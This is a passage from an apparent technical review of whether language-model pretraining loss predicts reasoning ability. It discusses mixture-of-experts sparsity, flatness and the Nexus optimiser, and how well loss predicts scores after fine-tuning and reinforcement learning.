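A dense one-layer model of width V can solve the problem. A layer's parameters grow with the square of its width, so a sparse model with K experts and the same total number of parameters can have only 1/√K of the dense model's width. If the dense model has width 1,000, a sparse model with 100 experts has width 100. With enough experts, the sparse model is too narrow to solve the problem.

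The theorem shows that experts can't replace width on this task, but it doesn't explain why adding them would make a model worse. It also covers only single-layer models that answer immediately, whereas real models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps.

For pure memorisation, by contrast, Jelassi and colleagues proved that sparse models have an advantage. To store labels for n random inputs, a dense model needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n, all of them active. A sparse model needs a similar total, but only about √(n·m) of them have to be active, where m is the model's width. For a million inputs and a width of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

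Training experiments showed the same contrast. How large a phone book 12-layer models could memorise depended on their total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense one with ten times as many. The models' accuracy at finding the shortest path in new 50-point graphs depended mainly on active parameters, and adding experts did not consistently improve it.

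The researchers then trained dense and sparse models on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. Sparse models matched dense ones with the same total number of parameters on factual questions, but did worse on common-sense and maths benchmarks. They also had a larger gap between their accuracy on maths problems from the training data and on new ones, although they had seen each training problem only once. This suggests they relied more on memorisation.

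But Jelassi and colleagues' results at equal loss differ from Nakamura and colleagues'. At the same perplexity on held-out text, Jelassi and colleagues' sparse models were better than dense ones at factual questions and about equally good at common sense and maths. Loss therefore predicted reasoning across the two designs, but not recall. In Nakamura and colleagues' later study, recall tracked loss and maths did not.

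The two studies agree that, at a given loss, sparser models are better at recall relative to maths. The amount of data may explain the rest of the difference. Jelassi and colleagues' largest models had 2.1 billion parameters and trained on 63 billion tokens, or 30 per parameter. These models may not have reached the range where Nakamura and colleagues saw maths scores get worse.

### More data and larger models

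The main limit on generalising from the decline in maths is the number of training tokens. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that with a larger corpus, the best design might be sparser, even for reasoning. Their explanation in terms of tokens per parameter implies this too, because a model trained on twice the data could have twice as many parameters before falling below 20 tokens for each.

They did train one model on eight times as much text, a total of 1 trillion tokens. It had a width of 2,048, 16 experts and k = 2:

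| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Recall gained far more than maths, but this is weak evidence against the idea that reasoning needs more data, because the longer run drew mostly on web pages. Maths made up about a quarter of the original mixture and, judging by the sizes of the sources, only about 7% of the larger one. The model therefore saw only roughly twice as much maths text in a run eight times as long. The experiment also can't show whether the best sparsity changed with the budget, because the researchers varied the budget for only one number of experts.

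In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) of Meta used more data per parameter to train dense and sparse models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1 billion active parameters. At equal training computation and without looping, greater sparsity consistently improved the average score on GSM8K and BBH, a collection of hard BIG-Bench tasks. Models with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion when they had at least 8 times as many experts as each token used.

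This is consistent with the decline that Nakamura and colleagues found. One of the small models had 1.3 billion total parameters and enough compute for about 280 billion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter. At that ratio, Nakamura and colleagues would also expect more experts to help. Chen and colleagues' sparsest models had 16 times as many experts as each token used, while the earlier study went up to 128 times.

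Leading open models are sparse and reason well. GLM-4.5, a 2025 model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses 32 billion of its 355 billion parameters for each token, with 8 of 160 routed experts active in most layers. Its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), gives a score of 91.0% on the 2024 AIME maths competition. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the model's successor was comparable on reasoning tests to Kimi-K2.5, another strong open model. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared open reasoning models by accuracy and compute, and found that mixture-of-experts models gave the best trade-offs on several hard science and maths tests.

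These models were trained on much more data than the ones in the experiment. GLM-4.5 trained on 23 trillion tokens, about 65 per total parameter. The model card for *GLM-5* lists 744 billion parameters and 28.5 trillion pretraining tokens, about 38 per parameter. If a peak near 20 tokens per parameter applied at this scale, both models could have been larger without passing it. Nobody has shown that it does, and we can't infer it from these models' success, because there are no denser versions trained on the same data for comparison.

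The experiment therefore shows that a developer with a fixed corpus can't use loss to decide how many experts to add, because loss keeps improving after maths scores have begun to fall. It doesn't show that sparse models reason badly. Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, found a similar problem in models that process images and text. They let tokens skip some of their experts while keeping average computation constant. Training loss fell as they allowed more skipping, but average scores on ten visual benchmarks peaked when about half the expert slots were empty and then declined. Most of those benchmarks test reading charts, documents and pictures, so loss and benchmark scores can diverge outside maths too.

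### Attention heads and learning rates

Nakamura and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 report as evidence that models with identical training loss can differ markedly in reasoning. GLM-4.5's developers report only that giving the model 2.5 times as many attention heads did not improve training loss but consistently improved results on reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and BBH. The comparison concerns attention heads, not sparsity, and the developers give no scores for it. It supports the claim that architecture can affect benchmark scores without lowering the loss, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

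Models with the same architecture and the same loss can also differ at maths. Nakamura and colleagues fixed the number of experts at 16 and k at 2, then varied the learning rate and the size of the random starting parameters. Among models that reached the same training loss, those with lower learning rates and smaller starting parameters did better at maths, while recall hardly changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose benchmarks contained no multi-step maths, had found that optimiser settings had little effect.

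## Equal loss from different optimisers

Nakamura and colleagues' learning-rate result raises the possibility that a model's abilities depend on how training reached a given loss, even when data and architecture stay the same. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) had already shown this in small models trained on artificial languages. It is harder to tell whether this also holds for ordinary language models and for reasoning.

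### Many parameter settings, one loss

Different parameters can produce the same predictions and therefore the same loss. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the correct overall factor is 6. If the loss is ½(ab − 6)², it is zero both at a = 2, b = 3 and at a = 1, b = 6. But if a rises by 0.1, the loss rises to 0.045 in the first case and to 0.18 in the second. The first setting lies in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

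A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. A lower trace means a flatter region. In the toy network the trace is a² + b², so it is 13 for the first setting and 37 for the second.

When different parameter settings have the same loss, a training procedure still ends up at one of them. Researchers call its tendency to favour some of these settings over others its implicit bias.

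The toy example also shows a weakness of flatness as an explanation, because both settings compute the same function. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this objection in the 2023 version of their paper, but reply that ordinary training rarely leaves a network's layers so unbalanced.

### Artificial languages with a known floor

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real text. Liu and colleagues therefore generated text from three sources whose exact probabilities they could compute: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which produces tokens according to a hidden state that changes at random) and a version of Meta's OPT restricted to 2,000 common tokens. The lowest possible losses were 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 respectively. The models trained on this text learned to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides, so their loss is not the next-token loss used elsewhere in this field.

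To measure transfer, the researchers trained a new output layer for a related task, such as identifying the grammatical symbol behind part of a sentence. They either kept the rest of the model fixed (a linear probe) or fine-tuned the whole model. They found three ways to change transfer while keeping the loss nearly the same.

Linear-probe accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar and 4.0 on the hidden Markov model when training continued after the loss had stopped falling. Enlarging the model added 6.9 points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text.

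The third was to add a training objective designed to make the model worse at later tasks without raising its loss. On the grammar, this gave the following results:

| Model | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Harmful extra objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is an imaginary model that represents a sentence as the list of correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but transfers worst, so the trained networks' representations must contain useful information that is hard to extract from the probabilities.

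Flatter models, which have a lower trace, scored higher. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model scored 55.7% with a trace of 8.0, while the model with the harmful objective scored 50.2% with a trace of 19.3. As model size increased from 9 million to 950 million parameters, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and linear-probe accuracy on Task B rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. These are correlations, and enlarging a model or changing its objective may affect much besides flatness.

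### Why training drifts towards flat regions

Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using a small random sample of text at each step. Even at the lowest possible loss, text is still partly unpredictable, so every sample pushes the parameters in some direction. The pushes average to zero, but they vary most in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues proved that this noise slowly moves the model along the set of equally good solutions towards flatter ones:

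dθ/dt = −(1/4B) · ∇Tr(H)

Here θ stands for the parameters, B for the number of examples in each sample and Tr(H) for the trace of the Hessian. ∇ is the gradient along only those directions that keep the loss at its minimum. One unit of t corresponds to 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate, so it is a million steps when η is 0.001.

The theorem assumes that the model is already at the minimum, that the best solutions form a smooth connected surface and that the learning rate is extremely small. It also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas most of the experiments used AdamW.

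A second theorem connects flatness to transfer in a language of balanced brackets. A one-layer transformer can fill in a missing bracket by counting the others, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions have zero loss, but counting is the flattest solution, and it also works on sequences whose brackets don't balance. The theorem shows that flatness can favour a reusable rule, but it covers only one very simple language.

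### How far the result reaches

The finding on model size seems to contradict Du and colleagues, whose models scored alike at equal loss regardless of size. They tested their models by prompting, and objected that part of the earlier literature concerned transfer learning, in which researchers train a pretrained model further on a task.

The choice between prompting models and training a new output layer on them matters most when their loss is near the lowest achievable value. Two models that have reached that value assign the same probabilities to the kind of text they trained on, so prompting them with such text can't distinguish them. Training a new output layer on each model can reveal differences, because the layer uses the model's internal representations.

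Large language models are also much further from the loss floor. The grammar model trained with AdamW was 0.008 above its floor, while Chinchilla was about 0.157 above its own, according to the corrected scaling law. Liu and colleagues noted that the effects were most prominent near the floor and that reaching it on real text was computationally difficult.

Their 2023 version added experiments on real text. They trained a 330-million-parameter model on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, with and without dropout and weight decay, two common safeguards against overfitting. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Both models had a loss of 1.85. Without the safeguards, accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 84.4% to 83.0% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, and from 62.9% to 60.2% on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another. The trace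 rose from 24.6 to 34.9.

The researchers then replaced the safeguards with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to keep a low loss even when its parameters shift slightly. The loss was higher, at 1.89, but accuracy recovered to 84.4% and 62.5%. The effect therefore extends beyond artificial languages, but the gains are small and appear after fine-tuning, and neither test needs long reasoning.

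### Nexus and agreement between data sources

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, address both parts of the objection by training next-token predictors on ordinary pretraining data and testing them without fine-tuning. They start from the premise that pretraining loss is an average over sources such as web text, code and mathematics, each with its own best parameter setting. Two models can have the same average loss even if these settings lie close together in one and far apart in the other.

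Chen and colleagues argue that a model should do better on new tasks when they lie close together. For simple bowl-shaped losses, they proved that

expected loss on a new task = pretraining loss + aσ²/K

where a is the steepness of the bowls, σ² the spread of the best settings and K the number of sources. If a is 1 and there are 10 sources, reducing the spread from 1.0 to 0.2 lowers the expected loss on a new task by 0.08 nats at the same pretraining loss. The result assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the sources, and its predicted benefit shrinks as their number grows.

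Finding each source's best setting during training would take too much computation, so Nexus is designed to make the gradients from different batches point in similar directions. If two sources have similar gradients, a step that improves the model on one also improves it on the other.

Normally AdamW receives the combined gradient of several small batches, all computed at the same parameters. Nexus instead moves a second copy of the model a short, fixed distance after each batch, so the next gradient comes from a slightly shifted position. After the last batch, AdamW uses the copy's total movement as its gradient. On average, and ignoring some error terms, this minimises

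γ · (sum of the losses) − γ² · (K − 1)/(4K) · (sum of the similarities between gradients)

where γ is the length of each short step and K is now the number of small batches. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. With a single batch the second term disappears. The method needs no extra gradient computations and slowed training by only 0.55% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 2.5% for one with 3 billion.

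### The results from 130 million to 3 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues compared AdamW with and without Nexus at five model sizes. The sizes below exclude the parameters that represent individual tokens. The largest model has 3 billion parameters when these are included.

| Parameters | Loss, AdamW | Loss, Nexus | GSM8K, AdamW | GSM8K, Nexus | Gain in average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
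| 130 million | 2.038 | 2.031 | 7% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| 300 million | 1.909 | 1.901 | 15% | 14% | 1.5 points |
| 520 million | 1.826 | 1.826 | 18% | 20% | 1.7 points |
| 1.2 billion | 1.714 | 1.707 | 30% | 37% | 2.6 points |
| 2.3 billion | 1.606 | 1.602 | 44% | 59% | 3.2 points |

At the largest size, Nexus lowered pretraining loss by 0.004, but it lowered loss on a separate in-house collection of text by 0.012 and average answer loss by 0.032. The 15% improvement on GSM8K is in percentage points, from 44% to 59%, a relative gain of 34%. Scores also rose by 8 points on MATH500, a set of harder maths problems, and by 4 on HumanEval. They didn't change on BBH and fell by 3.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, so not all reasoning scores improved.

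The GSM8K gain also varied greatly when the researchers changed the training of the largest model:

| Training | GSM8K, AdamW | GSM8K, Nexus | Fall in GSM8K answer loss | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 10% maths data | 44% | 59% | 0.032 | 3.2 points |
| Twice as many tokens | 54% | 62% | 0.016 | 3.7 points |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 60% | 59% | 0.043 | 2.4 points |
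| 40% maths data | 64% | 70% | 0.054 | 3.8 points |
| 70% maths data | 77% | 76% | 0.029 | 2.4 points |
| Public dataset | 44% | 47% | −0.014 | 2.2 points |

The main experiment, which found the 15-point gain in GSM8K accuracy, kept the learning rate constant for most of training and then reduced it. Switching to a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate gradually throughout training, lowered pretraining loss by about 0.08 for both optimisers and eliminated the gain.

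Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times at 1 billion parameters and twice at 3 billion, with the data in the same order each time. At 3 billion, the average benchmark score was 40.3% with Nexus and 37.4% without, and repeated runs differed by much less than this. Chen and colleagues report only averages over the benchmarks for these runs, so there is no repeated measurement of the gain on GSM8K itself.

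Accuracy was noisy even within one run. At 100,000 steps, close to the end of training, the AdamW model with the cosine schedule had higher average accuracy than Nexus, 41.4% to 39.9%, but at the end Nexus led by 43.4% to 41.0%. Nexus's average answer loss was lower by almost the same amount at both points, 0.031 and 0.030.

Every GSM8K score in the paper is a whole percentage, which suggests a sample of about 100 problems rather than the full test of 1,319. A score near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points. But in the main experiment, the model trained with Nexus solved more than 95% of the problems that the AdamW model solved, and many others, so a lucky choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap between their scores.

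The lower average answer loss is thus better supported than the 15-point jump, and it is large enough to matter. Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of its updates across directions, lowered average answer loss by 0.027, but it also lowered pretraining loss by 0.029. Nexus lowered average answer loss by at least as much with almost no change in pretraining loss, which is a counterexample to the idea that models with equal pretraining loss have equal ability.

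### Closeness, flatness or a different mixture

It is less clear why Nexus works. In the main experiment, the best parameters for GSM8K were only about 3% closer to the trained parameters than with AdamW. GSM8K showed the largest gain, but the similarity between its gradients and those of the training data fell from 0.037 to 0.033.

Nexus also led to models where the loss was much flatter. At step 50,000 of a run with 1 billion parameters, the curvature in the steepest direction was 1.6, compared with 8.3 for AdamW. Some of the benefit may therefore come from flatness, which Liu and colleagues studied. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate the two effects.

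Another possibility is that Nexus shifts learning towards rare kinds of text. As the share of maths in the training data rose from 10% to 70%, Nexus's gain on MMLU grew from 1.1 to 5.8 points, and its gain on GSM8K disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that Nexus acts like an automatic change to the data mixture. If so, the average loss could stay the same because a small increase in loss on common text offsets a larger decrease on rare text.

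The fixed step length might contribute to this, since it gives every small batch the same weight regardless of its gradient's size. Chen and colleagues tested normalised gradients without the rest of Nexus and found no benefit. But that test was equivalent to using a single batch per update, so it didn't test the effect of changing the balance between batches through normalisation.

### Comparisons with other optimisers

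More ordinary optimisers differ less. When Chen and colleagues plotted average answer loss against pretraining loss, the curves for AdamW and Muon almost coincided. They note that this agrees with *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which compared 11 optimisers. It also fits the earlier finding that ordinary optimiser settings barely change loss-to-loss curves. Muon's higher average score therefore seems to come from its lower loss, and a developer choosing between the two can reasonably use loss as a guide to the base model's average performance.

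Loss would be a misleading way to choose between Muon and Nexus. Muon had the lower pretraining loss (1.577 against 1.602), but Nexus had the higher average score (40.3% against 39.4%). Developers can't yet combine the advantages of the two, because Muon with Nexus did worse than AdamW with Nexus.

Reducing the batch size had a smaller effect in the same direction as Nexus. Late in training, AdamW with half the usual batch size had a lower answer loss than ordinary AdamW at the same pretraining loss. One would expect this from the theorem of Liu and colleagues if flatness helps, since smaller batches produce a stronger drift towards flat regions. But the smaller batches slowed learning so much that the finished model was worse on average.

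Fine-tuning can change how AdamW and Muon compare. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that Muon was far ahead of AdamW before fine-tuning on maths and code, but about level with it afterwards. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), small models pretrained with Muon on large amounts of data forgot more of their earlier training than those pretrained with AdamW. By contrast, *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) finds little evidence that switching optimisers between pretraining and fine-tuning harms the final model.

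Flatness does not reliably predict performance where loss fails, either. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with SAM were more robust to fine-tuning at equal pretraining loss, but for those comparisons they measured loss, not reasoning. They also argue that higher learning rates lead to flatter solutions, whereas Nakamura and colleagues' models did better at maths with lower learning rates. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon reached flatter solutions than AdamW on every fine-tuning dataset, but loss predicted the quality of the models' answers better than flatness did.

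## Whether loss predicts reasoning after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of the scores discussed so far came from base models. The models people use for hard problems have also been through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, and usually reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is useful to developers of such models only if it predicts scores after this further training. It predicted them very well in an experiment where the models differed only in size and amount of training, but worse than guessing in another where they differed in data and training objective.

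Researchers measure the final score as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, or as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

### The whole pipeline in chess

Running every training stage many times with large language models would cost too much, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They first trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the next token in records of human games, where each move takes four tokens.

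Fine-tuning then taught the models to reason by writing out moves before the solution. For each puzzle, the researchers sampled several continuations from a pretrained model, merged their shared beginnings to form a tree, and wrote out the tree as a sequence of moves followed by the correct solution. In the last stage, the models attempted new puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

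The researchers ran reinforcement learning on models of four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, starting from copies with different amounts of pretraining. Over the range tested, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation spent on reinforcement learning:

score = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here L is the pretraining loss on held-out games, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the computation used for reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of computation, C₀, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase. If f is 40% and g is 8 points, the model scores 32% with a tenth of the reference amount.

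Models with lower pretraining loss almost always ended with higher scores. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the Spearman correlation between loss and score was −0.93 at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and −0.99 at 10²⁰. These scores come from the fitted lines, so they are extrapolations for runs that stopped before reaching those amounts. Loss predicted scores better after a lot of reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning evens out differences in how well the models learned the format of the worked examples.

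Models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. The slope g correlated at 0.84 with the logarithm of the pretraining token count, and model size added only a little predictive power. Reinforcement learning therefore tended to widen the gap between well and poorly pretrained models, except on easy puzzles, where the best models were already close to the maximum score.

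### Why chess favours a tight link

All these models used the same tokenizer, optimiser and basic architecture, and the same kind of data, so the experiment excluded most of the changes that can shift the relation between loss and reasoning. But when Nakamura and colleagues varied the sparsity of their models, a model with lower loss could still be worse at maths after reinforcement learning.

Averaging is also much less of a problem in chess, because a good move nearly always depends on the position, so the loss on games is already close to a measure of the skill that puzzles test. Shen and colleagues mention that chess also differs from language in having a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, answers that can be checked exactly, and no world knowledge mixed in with the reasoning. They warn against using their fitted numbers as predictions for language models.

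They also tested a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of maths text. They took 14 copies from different points in training, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning with problems from GSM8K and other maths sets. As before, copies with lower pretraining loss reached higher final scores, and the link became tighter with more reinforcement learning.

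This is closer to ordinary practice, but all 14 copies come from one main training run. Loss falls as such a run continues, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lower loss from that of training on more text. It also can't show whether loss would predict which of two training recipes is better.

### Fifty versions of one model

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested that kind of choice. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, each time on 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in the mixture of sources, the length of the documents, or the training objective, which was to predict the next token, fill in missing stretches of text, or do both.

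The researchers fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task and compared all 1,225 possible pairs. For each pair, they checked whether a signal available before fine-tuning picked the version that did better afterwards. They measured both kinds of perplexity on held-out text from The Pile:

| Signal | Common sense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
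| Perplexity on the next token | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on missing stretches of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on the retrieval questions with a few examples in the prompt | 70% | 77% | 70% |

A developer who chose by ordinary perplexity would have picked the worse version almost two times out of three.

An accuracy so far below 50% means that perplexity was informative, but that lower perplexity usually went with worse performance after fine-tuning. The mixture of objectives probably explains this. Training a model to fill in missing text can help with later fine-tuning, as earlier research had found, but it leaves less time for training on next-token prediction. Ordinary perplexity would then partly measure which objective a version was trained on.

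The result is therefore strong evidence against using perplexity to compare models with different training objectives, but weaker evidence about models that were all trained to predict the next token. The study did not test maths problems or use reinforcement learning.

Even a classifier that combined five of the better signals was right for only about 75% of pairs, and it did worst when the two versions ended up with similar scores. The 50 versions were all the same size and had the same amount of further training, whereas the chess models varied widely in both. Large differences in loss are easier to interpret than the small ones between finished candidates.

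### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Pretraining the same model for longer can lower its loss and still leave it worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned them on a set of conversations. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving on every benchmark up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks such as ARC. It did no better than a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

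Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, a strong name for a drop of 2% or 3%. Their explanation is that longer training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised the web loss more in models that had trained for longer. Invented numbers show how this can cancel the benefit of more training:

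| Pretraining tokens | Loss before the change | Increase caused by the change | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 2.50 | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| 2 trillion | 2.45 | 0.07 | 2.52 |
| 3 trillion | 2.43 | 0.12 | 2.55 |

The turning point comes earlier when the changes are larger. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned the small models on GSM8K, code and other data with fixed learning rates. At high learning rates, even the loss on the fine-tuning task eventually got worse with more pretraining. This fits Watts and colleagues' finding that flatter models are more robust to fine-tuning.

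It is unclear how many models this affects. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline after 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 per parameter. If the ratio is what matters, the largest models are probably safe, but small ones built to run cheaply may not be. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

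The OLMo checkpoints also came from different points in one training run, so their learning rates differed when training stopped. Springer and colleagues avoided this problem with the small models, but they measured those models' loss instead of their reasoning. They left reinforcement learning to later work.

Other results on long pretraining are mixed. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), loss on unfamiliar conversations levelled off or rose slightly with longer pretraining, but copies of the model saved late in training were about as good at chat as the final model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a larger effect on reasoning. After post-training on maths, a copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on the science test GPQA, and one saved at 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. GPQA has only a few hundred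 questions, so part of that gap may be due to chance.

### More than 100 models through four stages

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided the learning-rate problem by giving every model its own complete schedule. They trained more than 100 models, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters, on up to 320 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the runs below, each model then trained on another 50 billion tokens, mostly maths text, followed by fine-tuning on 100,000 maths examples and reinforcement learning on 100,000 others:

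| Parameters | Tokens of web text | Maths after fine-tuning | Maths after reinforcement learning | Other reasoning after reinforcement learning, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 65.3% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 64.9% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 62.6% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 60.2% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 66.2% |

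Increasing the smaller model's web text from 80 to 320 billion tokens added only 2 points in maths. Shen and colleagues argue that such a plateau is compatible with their law, because pretraining loss also falls slowly by then. Their argument does not explain the decline in the last column, which covers code, logic, tables and common sense.

The larger model's results are harder to reconcile with the chess result. The corrected Chinchilla formula, although it describes a different corpus, suggests a loss of about 2.25 for 4 billion parameters and 80 billion tokens, and 2.30 for 1 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Yet the 4-billion-parameter model did worse in every column. Doubling its web text to 160 billion tokens lowers its expected loss by only 0.05 but nearly doubles its maths score after fine-tuning. One unlucky run at 80 billion tokens could explain both the low scores and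 the large improvement.

The kind of training text mattered more than the amount. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model that had skipped the maths training stage scored 6.0% on a corrected version of GSM8K. The score was 19.3% with 50 billion tokens of maths text, and 21.0% with 42 billion tokens of maths and 8 billion of web text. The maths stage also made the models worse at tests such as HellaSwag and PIQA, and it probably raised their web loss. If so, a developer who judged the models by web loss might have rejected the stage that more than tripled the maths score.

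In models trained without the maths text, reinforcement learning lowered some scores below their level after fine-tuning alone. When a model rarely produces correct solutions, reinforcement learning has few to reward.

### Reinforcement learning needs some right answers

The chess study used GRPO, which reinforces the attempts that score above the average for their problem. If every attempt at a problem fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from it. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, give the strength of the signal as

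p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

where p is the chance that an attempt is right and g the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5, 0.017 when p is 0.02, and less than 0.0001 when p is 0.0001.

Average loss does not show how many problems are out of reach in this way. Take two models and ten problems, each with one correct solution (the numbers are invented):

| | Model A | Model B |
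|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct solution | 0.9 on six problems, 0.0001 on four | 0.02 on all ten |
| Average answer loss | 3.75 | 3.91 |
| Problems solved with one attempt each | 5.4 | 0.2 |
| Problems solved with 100 attempts each | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Chance of a right answer in eight attempts at its hardest problem | 0.08% | 15% |

Suppose model A has a lower loss than model B and does far better on the first attempt at a set of ten problems. On four of them, A would almost never produce a right answer for reinforcement learning to reinforce. B could improve on all ten with reinforcement learning, so it might overtake A.

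Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a theory. They define the coverage profile of a model as

Cov_N = probability that π(y|x) ÷ π̂(y|x) ≥ N

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the distribution of the training data, π(y|x) its probability in that distribution and π̂(y|x) its probability under the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because Cov_N is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely. If the data always give the correct solution, then at N = 100 model A has a value of 0.4 and model B a value of 0.

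Chen and colleagues proved that coverage determines how well a model does when it makes about N attempts and a checker picks the best. Loss gives only a weak guarantee. If K is the model's excess loss above the floor, added up over the whole response, then

Cov_N ≤ K/(ln N − 1)

For both models in the example, the right-hand side is above 1 at N = 100. A share can't exceed 1 anyway, so the loss puts no further limit on it.

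Long answers make this worse because the excess loss adds up across tokens. A 1,000-token solution with an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token has a total excess of 10 nats. Guaranteeing from the loss alone that the model covers 90% of such solutions would require an N of about e¹⁰¹. In experiments on a graph problem, the excess loss grew with the length of the answer, but coverage did not get worse.

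A model can have good coverage even when its loss is very high. Suppose a response occurs one time in a thousand and never appears among 100 training examples. The model that fits those examples best gives that response a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it misses only 0.1% of responses. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that training on next-token prediction improves coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss on new data. Next-token training may therefore prepare a model well for reinforcement learning even when its loss is a poor way to compare the resulting models.

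In the graph experiments, loss kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The copy of the model with the lowest loss was not the best when allowed many attempts. A procedure that compared copies with each other on coverage chose a better one.

The theory assumes that the training data contain correct solutions often enough, and its proof covers only picking the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the role of coverage in methods such as GRPO is less well understood. Nobody can calculate coverage exactly on real text because the true probabilities are unknown, but pass@k with a large k is a practical substitute.

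Evidence from the two pipelines suggests that pretraining has more influence on which problems a model can solve at all, and reinforcement learning more on how reliably it solves them. In the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@16, while more pretraining improved pass@16. In EvoLM, pass@16 fell sharply after more than four passes through the reinforcement-learning problems. The division is not strict, because on hard chess puzzles reinforcement learning sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, and sometimes raised the probability of wrong ones.

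### Choosing a model to train further

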